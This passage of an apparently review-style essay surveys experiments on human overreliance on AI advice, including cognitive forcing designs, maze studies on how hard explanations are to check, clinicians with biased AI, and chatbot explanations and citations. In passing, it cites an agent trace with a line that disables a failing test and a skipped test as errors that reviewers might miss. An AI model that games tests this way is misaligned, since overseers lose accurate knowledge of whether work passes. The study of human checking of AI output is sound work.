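The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people who saw wrong suggestions still did much worse than people with no AI. On the full decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, but each participant saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

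Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones, at 2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

None of the forcing designs made the explanation itself easier to check, but two of them made thinking less of a burden relative to accepting the AI's recommendation, so the results fit the cost account as well as the bias account. People who have to wait 30 seconds lose almost nothing by working on the problem in that time, and people who have already answered have already thought it through.

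### The effect on good advice

An interface that makes people more suspicious could also make them reject correct suggestions. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the published averages for all questions allow a rough estimate of how people did when the AI was right. By this estimate, they identified the main source of carbohydrates about 72% of the time with the simple design and about 67% with forcing. For the full decision, the figures are 46% and 41%.

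The five-point loss gives the objection some support, though a difference that small could be due to chance in a study of this size. If the loss is real, it would also explain why forcing barely changed overall accuracy, because a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions roughly cancels a loss of five points on the other three quarters.

Whether forcing is worthwhile then depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much its errors matter. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, forcing would make them lose more right answers than they gained once the AI was wrong less than about 20% of the time. But if accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much damage as losing a right one, forcing would still help with an AI that was wrong only 3% of the time.

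Making people write their own response before they see the AI's may tire them. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to do this. Writing first didn't offset the harm from the AI's hallucinations (made-up statements), and participants relied more on the AI when they didn't have to write first. The proposed explanation is that they found the extra writing too much effort and compensated by leaning on the AI when they could.

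The update design makes little sense for agents, since a programmer who has to write the code first doesn't need an agent. The on-demand design is closer to a collapsed display, but it hides the answer as well as the explanation. A collapsed display hides only the evidence, so it gives people no reason to think before they see the answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies cognitive forcing to the plans an AI shows in writing tasks, which is closer to agent work. It warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

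### People who enjoy thinking

*Need for cognition* is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split their participants at the median. In the upper half, cognitive forcing cut overreliance on the AI for identifying the main source of carbohydrates from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on the full decision rose from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, but only the upper half's increase was significant.

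The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing mostly helps people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When the AI was wrong, both halves of the participants improved by similar amounts at identifying the main source of carbohydrates, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. A significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the halves differ.

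With simple explanations, people who enjoy thinking overrelied more than the others did, because the others more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't recommended (38% of the time compared with 16%). A low overreliance figure therefore isn't proof of careful checking, since people can also avoid overreliance by making their own mistakes.

The half who enjoy thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while the other half did not. A designer who tests forcing designs might therefore get the most complaints from the people they help most.

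### Seeing the whole model

Another approach is to show people exactly how the AI works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. The workers saw predictions from a simple formula that added up amounts such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some also saw the formula. It used two features of the apartment for some participants and eight for others, but everyone saw all eight.

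The two-feature formula was easy to understand, and people who saw it were best at guessing what it would predict. They didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, though that would have made them more accurate. In Bansal and colleagues' comparison, people's average error was $331,000 when they worked alone and $232,000 when they had the formula, while the formula's own average error was $200,000.

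The researchers then tested people on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it counted the bathrooms without adjusting for the single bedroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they heard about the model, as in the update design. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the mistake than people who didn't. The researchers suggested two possible reasons for the difference. The numbers in the formula might have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, a kind of information overload. Or the cause might have been anchoring, since participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction,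 and those who could see the formula guessed closer to its inflated price.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing, but people who saw the formula still corrected less. Some participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

This fits the overload theory, and so does a later finding that people made the largest errors on ordinary apartments when they saw the full eight-feature formula. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula, which gives people little information. Perhaps seeing the sum made the price look justified, and the message cast doubt on it. Whether the cause is overload or persuasion matters to designers, because a shorter explanation would reduce overload but might be just as persuasive.

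Either way, the message made checking easier by showing people where to look. The formula's high value per bathroom could also have helped them. The researchers had used it to design an apartment that the formula would get wrong, but participants, who saw the same number on their screens, mostly didn't connect it to the error.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, but they hadn't tested this. The suggestion gives limited support for collapsed displays of an agent's trace. Their model used the same formula for every apartment, while a trace contains evidence about a particular job, such as the line that disabled a failing test, so hiding it removes more information.

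### Clinicians with a biased AI

Professionals might make better use of explanations than online workers. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues that tested this with an AI that was sometimes systematically wrong. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used written cases and chest X-rays to estimate the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in patients with acute respiratory failure.

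Half of the clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, and the other half also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased ones. Without AI, the clinicians were 73% accurate. The table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
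| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased AI, the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. The trial can't rule out that explanations recovered up to about seven points of accuracy, but even that would have left the clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this would have had good reason to distrust the prediction, but would then have had to make the diagnosis alone. It is unclear from the accuracy figures whether clinicians overlooked the highlights, misunderstood them, or saw the problem and were swayed anyway.

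A smaller study, reported in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, had a similar result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI and 88.5% after the AI added explanations, but the gain from explanations wasn't statistically significant. The radiologists mentioned earlier did find lung lesions more precisely with explainable AI, so the medical evidence isn't all negative.

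### Explanations in fluent prose

Most of these experiments used highlighted words, heat maps or formulas, but language models can now explain a recommendation in fluent prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared such explanations at different levels of persuasiveness and found no meaningful gain in accuracy. People took longer to decide and relied on the AI more, and their reliance increased at least as much when its predictions were wrong as when they were right.

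*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations slightly raised appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined several kinds of data into one piece of advice and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind. But explanations changed how often people followed right and wrong advice by about the same amount, and the paper cautions against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart. If an AI is right most of the time, people can become more accurate just by following it more. Giving separate advice had a clearer drawback, because people then overrode the AI less often when it was wrong.

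These results suggest that crude explanations don't fully account for the pattern from 2021. It may work better to choose explanations that supply what the user is missing. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people predicted house prices with an AI that had information they couldn't interpret themselves. The AI's help cut their error by 6.0 percentage points without an explanation, by 5.9 with a standard explanation showing how much each feature had contributed, and by 6.9 when the explanation also showed what the AI could add to their own judgement. The extra gain is small, but it supports Guo and colleagues' argument that explanations help when they supply something people haven't already used.

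### Averages across many studies

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23).

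Neither explanations from the AI nor a display of its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and the researchers suggest that the field might spend less effort on both. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one study that used the same interface for several tasks, people scored 81% at identifying birds and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. The researchers think that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

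The result for explanations is hard to interpret because it averages over every kind of explanation. If a few kinds made checking easier and most didn't, the average could easily show no effect. The analysis also compares different experiments, which varied in much more than their explanations. About 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options, and the analysis is limited by its age, since the studies are from before coding agents were common.

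*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), a newer analysis of the same studies, suggests that explanations might help when participants are told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), though that estimate is uncertain and could be zero. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations.

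Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable, and explanations may help them see why. But none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about those studies could be responsible. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, however, participants got feedback after every question and did better with the AI than the person or the AI did alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. With agents, feedback may come so late that the programmer no longer remembers the trace.

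### How hard was it to check?

Few of these experiments measured how much time or effort checking took. Bansal and colleagues report about 17 seconds per review and a minute per LSAT question, but these times include reading the question and choosing an answer. Buçinca and colleagues asked how difficult the task was, and the average ratings were 2.86 out of 5 for simple designs and 2.84 for forcing designs. The 2026 experiment on persuasive explanations recorded response times, but people who take longer may be checking carefully or just reading more text.

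It's hard to tell why an explanation failed without measuring checking separately. The explanation may have been too slow to check or too easy to misread, or people may have ignored it. Fok and Weld argue that most of these explanations never allowed verification, but they proposed this after the results were known. A better experiment would have one group check every answer with the explanations, and would measure how long they took and how many errors they found. A second group could use the same explanations however they liked. If easier checking reduces overreliance, the second group should accept fewer errors with the explanations that the first group checked quickly and accurately.

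The short tasks also limit how far the results apply to agents. Someone who can judge a beer review in 17 seconds has almost no time to save by checking an explanation instead. If redoing an agent's work would take a day, a ten-minute check could be very valuable, so the failure of highlights on beer reviews is weak evidence against showing agent steps. The rise in overreliance seems more likely to carry over to agents. A programmer can believe an agent's fluent account of its work without ever opening the trace, and doing so is more tempting when there is more work to redo.

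## Experiments that change how hard an explanation is to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies to test whether easier checking reduces overreliance. Participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In two of the studies, the researchers kept the task the same and changed how hard the explanation was to check.

### The maze task

People had to find the true exit of a maze from four possible exits, after the AI had suggested one. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed would still match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, so measured overreliance can be 25% even when no one relies on the AI. In a task with only two possible answers, guessing would produce 50%.

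The AI was normally right on 80% of the mazes. In pilot tests, people working alone were right on 83.5%, so copying the AI had no obvious advantage in accuracy. The AI's explanation showed the true path to the exit when its answer was right and a path through a wall when its answer was wrong.

The participants were online workers in the United States who earned $4 for about 20 minutes. In most of the studies, they practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they were right. They got no feedback in the main phase, and the researchers never told them how accurate the AI was. These details matter because even a progress bar or a name for the AI changed the pilot results.

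### Larger mazes

Study 1 compared the AI's suggestion alone with the suggestion plus a highlighted path. The mazes were small (10 squares a side), medium (25) or large (50). The researchers kept a small maze only if all six testers had solved it, and a medium or large one only if at least one tester had failed. In the main phase, 170 people worked on 30 small and medium mazes, six of them with wrong suggestions. Another 170 worked on only 15 large mazes, because these took longer.

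Highlights reduced overreliance in the large mazes but made no clear difference in the small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in the medium mazes too. They write in the caption of a summary table that explanations reduced overreliance in easier tasks, but this appears to be a mistake, because their chart and estimates show a benefit only in the large mazes.

These are the main estimates from the first four studies. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first.

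| Study | Mazes | Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | No explanation vs highlights | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Medium | No explanation vs highlights | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Large | No explanation vs highlights | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Medium | Written directions vs highlights | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Large | Written directions vs highlights | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
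| 3 | Large | No explanation vs highlights that stop at the wall | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 |
| 3 | Large | Full highlights vs highlights that stop at the wall | 1.48 | −0.49 to 3.60 |
| 4 | Large | Low bonus vs high bonus | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | Large | No explanation vs highlights | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

The paper gives no unit for these numbers, but they can't be percentage points because another interval in Study 3 reaches 154. They are probably log-odds, a standard scale for yes-or-no outcomes. On that scale, 1.74 means that highlights cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 5.7. Someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without highlights would accept about 15% with highlights, or between 6% and 29% using the ends of the interval.

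The estimates rise with maze size, as the cost account predicts, but the evidence for that trend is weaker than the evidence that highlights helped in large mazes. The intervals overlap, and the researchers didn't test whether the benefit was bigger in large mazes than in the others. A moderate benefit in medium mazes would fit the data well. The highlights may have had little overreliance to reduce in small mazes, where the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion without explanations were about 50 times lower than in medium mazes.

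In an exploratory analysis, highlights also made people more accurate in the large mazes, so the highlights did more than make people distrust every suggestion.

### Written directions and marked errors

In Study 2, Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced the highlights with a list of moves, such as "left, up, right, up". The list describes the same kind of path, but the reader has to trace it through the maze one move at a time. Overreliance was higher with the written directions than with highlights in both medium and large mazes. The directions also did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation at any maze size.

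The researchers point out that the directions didn't noticeably increase overreliance either, as they might have if any explanation at all made people trust the AI more. But participants weren't randomly assigned to see written directions or highlights. All 170 new participants saw directions, and the people who saw highlights came from Study 1, so some of the difference could come from who happened to sign up each time.

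Study 3 used only large mazes and tested two displays meant to make errors as obvious as possible. In one, the highlight stopped where the path hit a wall, and in the other, it continued past the wall in blue. Only 16 people saw the first display and 15 saw the second, and the researchers treated the study as exploratory.

Nobody who saw the blue highlights accepted any of the three wrong suggestions they were shown. That covers 45 decisions, but they came from only 15 people. If 18% of all such workers were prone to accepting these errors, a group of 15 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Workers who rejected the AI's exit also didn't necessarily solve the maze, since three other exits remained.

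The blue highlight worked as an alarm because it appeared only when the AI was wrong. People could learn during practice to reject any answer with blue in it, without looking at the walls. Software that can detect where to start colouring the path blue can also detect that the answer is wrong, so it could withhold the answer instead. A program can easily flag some agent errors in this way, such as a skipped test, but probably not others, such as the formula copied from the wrong physical system in Schwartz's draft.

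Stanford HAI's article about the research, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), describes the benefit of more intuitive highlights as "especially true for the most difficult mazes". Nobody tested the blue highlights in easier mazes, so their results can't support that comparison.

### Paying for accuracy, and paying for explanations

In Study 4, 114 people worked on large mazes, half of them with highlights showing the path. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5, while highlights cut them by a factor of about 12.

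The verification cost account predicts both effects. The analysis of the bonus combined people with and without highlights, so it doesn't show whether money helped more when checking was easy. Each person also saw only four wrong suggestions.

Study 4 is valuable mainly as a repeat of Study 1's result with new people. The first three studies share participants, which is why their sample sizes add up to more than the stated total of 731:

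| Study | People analysed | New people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 340 |
| 2 | 340 | 170 |
| 3 | 286 | 31 |
| 4 | 114 | 114 |
| 5 | 76 | 76 |
| Total | 1,156 | 731 |

Studies 1, 2 and 3 all include the same 85 people who saw highlights in large mazes. If those people happened to be unusually careful, highlights would look good in all three studies. Study 4 makes that explanation much less likely.

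Study 5 used Westbrook and colleagues' method to measure how much people valued explanations. People chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. After five choices, the gap between the two offers showed how many credits they would give up for the explanation. People gave up 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones (95% interval 5 to 29). They also gave up 19 more for highlights than for written directions (10 to 28). In medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

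If someone chose the explanation twice in a row, the published formula would lower the offer from 50 credits to 25 and then raise it to 37.5, when it should have lowered it again. If the experiment used this formula, the exact amounts are unreliable, though the order in which people ranked the displays may still be correct.

In Study 5, Vasconcelos and colleagues show that people will pay to save effort, but they don't relate what each person paid to how many errors that person accepted. They therefore go too far in concluding that people make a strategic decision to overrely. People can also like an explanation that doesn't help them, as they did in the beer review experiment.

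### Were the checks quick, or conclusive?

The maze studies have a bigger problem as a test of verification cost. Wrong explanations always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the highlighted path found the error quickly and could be sure of it. In the earlier formula, highlights lowered *c*, the cost of checking, and probably raised *d*, the detection rate. Either change could have reduced overreliance.

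Fok and Weld note that when a path crosses a wall, the suggested exit could still be right, because another path might be legal. That never happened in these studies, because the AI gave bad paths only with wrong exits. Real systems can give a faulty explanation for a right answer, and people who then reject the answer are underrelying. Vasconcelos and colleagues used perfect explanations to keep explanation quality from affecting the results.

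The written directions come closest to separating the effort of checking from how conclusive the check is, because they too could prove a suggestion wrong but took more work to follow. However, someone tracing dozens of moves through a large maze can easily lose their place and miss the point where the path hits a wall. The researchers didn't report how many errors people found when they did check, so the directions may have failed because people skipped them or followed them badly.

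An experiment could separate the effects of speed and conclusiveness by adding a highlight that shows only the first half of the path. It would be quick to check, but some wrong answers would look correct because the path crosses a wall only in the second half. If people accepted more wrong answers with this highlight than with full written directions, conclusiveness would matter more than speed.

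Measuring conclusiveness directly would also help. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a metric for whether an AI's justifications help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and reports that improving conclusiveness requires outside information suited to the subject. This fits the maze task, where the walls are visible on the screen regardless of what the AI says.

### Crowd workers and a failed first attempt

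In Studies 1 to 3, participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, so the fastest way to earn the money was to accept every AI answer. Professionals have more reason to check, but they may also have less time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research in which clinicians were too busy to study explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence of clinical validation instead. Some participants also enjoyed the mazes, and people may put less effort into checking work that bores them.

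Vasconcelos and colleagues don't know whether the results extend to high-stakes decisions, long-term users or open-ended tasks with no single right answer. Much agent work is open-ended. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also argues that limitations keep the theory from generalising to other kinds of work with explainable AI.

Before the maze experiments, the team ran two preregistered studies, described in an appendix, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with an AI's help. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The researchers saw no large effect, so they stopped far short of the planned number of participants and didn't report the results.

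The researchers' explanation is that five paragraphs are still easy to skim. Among people who did the hard version without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other described skimming, scanning or searching. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after the studies had failed. Looking up an answer in a text is also closer to most real checking than solving a maze is, so the maze results may show what happens when an explanation saves an unusual amount of work. In the Stanford HAI article, Vasconcelos says that developers have few explanation techniques that take substantially less work to check than doing the task by hand.

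### Passages from the source, or an AI's account of it

Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025), in *WebXAII*, rebuilt the maze study's interface and procedure to demonstrate software for running such experiments, but their work was not a replication of its results. Other researchers have changed how hard checking is in more ordinary tasks.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these experiments. In it, 162 online workers judged 15 answers that an AI had apparently extracted from three news articles about conservation research. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third against an explanation written by a language model.

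| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overreliance (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Underreliance (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are rough estimates calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with the AI explanation were clearly worse at spotting wrong answers than either other group.

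These results count strongly against the view that making an answer quicker to check is enough to reduce overreliance. People made the fastest judgements with the AI explanation but also overrelied the most, apparently because it was quick to read but didn't establish whether the answer was right. With the passages, they were 13 seconds faster than with the full article and showed no sign of more overreliance, though they rejected more right answers. The software chose passages with wording similar to the answer's, so it may sometimes have left out the sentence people needed to confirm the answer.

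Part of the AI explanation's effect may come from how Irons and colleagues introduced it. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes produced an argument against a wrong answer. Participants who thought the explanation was an independent check had good reason to believe it.

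The researchers also excluded responses when people had opened too little of the supporting material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. This makes the comparison of the three materials cleaner, but it removes many of the people who chose not to check. So the experiment is better evidence about what people find when they check than about whether they are more likely to check when it is easier.

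Accuracy was similar in all three groups for short facts, such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. An agent's final report is more like a summary, so an explanation that works for simple facts may not work for the report. However, the breakdown by answer type was exploratory, and the participants were members of the public with little at stake.

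In *The Decision to Verify*, the experiment on warm and neutral chatbots, some participants fact-checked information by asking the same chatbot that had provided it. This takes little effort, but it is an even less conclusive check because the chatbot may repeat a mistake.

### Evidence one click away

Easier access seems to make people look at evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI got wrong. Two evidence documents for each claim were one click away in the same window. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The researchers say that only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that linked to outside websites.

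The gap is large, but it comes from comparing different experiments. Participants in this experiment had up to five minutes per claim and used an AI that was wrong half the time, which makes checking more worthwhile. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance.

Warren and colleagues varied the explanations. Some people saw reasons for the verdict, some saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict and a certainty figure. With no written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% and 55% in the groups that saw one. People apparently used the explanations as a partial substitute for the evidence. Yet the groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates (36% without an explanation, 39% and 32% with one), and the differences could be due to chance.

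An agent's trace could offer the same kind of access, but the documents in this experiment were ready to read and chosen for their relevance. A user who clicks to open 200 lines of test results still has to do most of the checking.

### Links from each claim to its evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface much like the network of claims and evidence that Ma proposed for research papers. The interface splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in the source papers, marks unsupported claims and points out what the answer omits. The comparison interface had ordinary source links that opened the quoted text.

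Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each used both interfaces, one to edit an AI-written comparison of four papers about Mars exploration and the other to edit a defence of one of the papers. The drafts were about 300 words long, and participants had about 20 minutes for each.

The detailed links made people trust the AI less, with an average trust rating of 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 for the ordinary links. But people kept about as much of its text. Similarity to the original draft was 0.75 with the detailed links and 0.73 with the ordinary ones, where 1 means no edits.

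This apparent failure to replicate the maze result is weak evidence against it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much text people changed but didn't count the errors they left in. Correcting a false number changes one word, while polishing the style can change fifty. With only 26 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

It also isn't clear that the new interface made checking easier. Participants found it less usable and rated their mental workload almost the same with both interfaces. If the detailed links took as much effort to use as they saved, the verification-cost account wouldn't predict any change in reliance. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes another tool that finds the source text behind an AI's answer, but its user evidence consists of ratings. Eight people judged its excerpts to contain the right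 amount of information 82% of the time.

After finding an unsupported claim, the NASA participants also had to work out what the papers did support and rewrite the passage themselves. Maze solvers had little of this extra work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people kept the AI's text to avoid this kind of demanding work. Someone using an agent can often send the draft back instead.

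## Experiments on the length, explanations and sources of chatbot answers

Chatbots usually add an explanation to their answers, whether or not the user wants one. Someone who asks whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil gets a yes or no, a paragraph of figures and perhaps a few links. The extra material can change how much people rely on the answer in three ways:

1. It can give them grounds for a check. If the paragraph includes both populations, the reader can divide one by the other.
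2. It can act as a sign of quality, even if nobody reads it. A long answer with links looks well researched.
3. It takes time to read.

A longer answer usually has three effects in the earlier formula at once. It gives the reader more information to check the answer with, which raises the detection rate or lowers the cost of checking. It takes longer to read, which adds to that cost. It also looks like a better answer, which makes the AI seem more likely to be right. Comparing long answers with short ones therefore doesn't show which effect is responsible for any difference in the results.

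### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked online workers to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and the questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects. In the experiment on length, 179 people saw three kinds of explanation. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

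People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers without reasons. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the *area under the curve*, which here means the chance that someone rates a random right answer higher than a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference between the two.

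The models' ordinary explanations left out some of the information in their internal probabilities. Those probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, while people who read the explanations scored about 0.6. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence, people's ratings tracked the model's accuracy more closely. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions still didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

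Steyvers and colleagues think that people processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a cue. That's plausible, but the experiment didn't record what anyone read. Careful readers could also have become more confident, because longer explanations contain more reasons, and someone who doesn't know the subject may find a wrong argument convincing. The experiment does show that longer text raised confidence without giving people grounds they could use to check the answer.

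People may also catch errors best in answers of medium length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge 15 answers written by GPT-5 to questions from a critical thinking test. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words. By the researchers' estimates, people caught 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But only seven of the answers were wrong, two or three at each length, and the errors in the medium ones may just have been more obvious. The study also can't separate the effect of length from that of reading time, as the researchers acknowledge.

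The planted errors changed only the final yes or no and left the reasoning intact, so anyone who followed the reasoning could see that the conclusion contradicted it. Some participants did, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". Most still accepted wrong conclusions in the short and long answers.

### Citations that few people check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, come closest to isolating the effect of a sign of quality. They had 303 online workers ask ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. Some participants got addresses picked at random from those for other people's questions.

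People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations earned no more trust than one. They moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. Doing so only revealed the source's address, so counting it as checking is generous. In the other 90% of cases, people saw only a number, which took no time to read and gave them nothing to check. The citations also didn't indicate a better answer, because the software found them by searching the web after ChatGPT had finished writing.

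People describe themselves as more careful than this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey in which about 75% of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least sometimes.

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, which is hard to explain because the citations looked identical to anyone who didn't check them with the mouse. Either the few people who checked reacted very strongly, or the groups differed for some other reason. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The experiment measured trust, so it can't show how many wrong answers the citations led people to accept.

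People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

### Explanations and sources in one experiment

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their preregistered experiment, 308 online workers answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The explanations were single paragraphs from ChatGPT, and the sources were real and mostly accurate. Participants could open the sources but weren't supposed to search the web themselves.

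| Shown with the answer | Underreliance | Overreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.8% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 21.8% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 26.6% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 20.1% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more right and wrong answers, much as the highlights on beer reviews did. Sources on their own reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in overreliance.

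One possible reason is that people rated explanations without sources 5.5 on a seven-point scale for how well they justified Theta's answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations also satisfied people's curiosity. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one.

These overreliance figures are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong. Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Many who agreed with a wrong answer would probably have given the same answer without any AI. This doesn't invalidate the comparison between displays, but it makes 78% a poor estimate of overreliance on ordinary questions.

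People could use sources to check an answer or take their presence as a sign of quality. Kim and colleagues recorded clicks, which helps to separate the two. People opened a source for 26% of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source accepted its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't and 81% when there were no sources. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more suspicious or more diligent to start with. They also spent longer on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1.

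A 63% acceptance rate is still very high for people who had just opened a relevant source. A link leads to a whole page, where the reader has to find the right fact and notice that it conflicts with the answer. Checking sources can expose errors, though. In the team's earlier study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted the answer at first but found the mistake after checking the sources.

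### Explanations that contradict themselves

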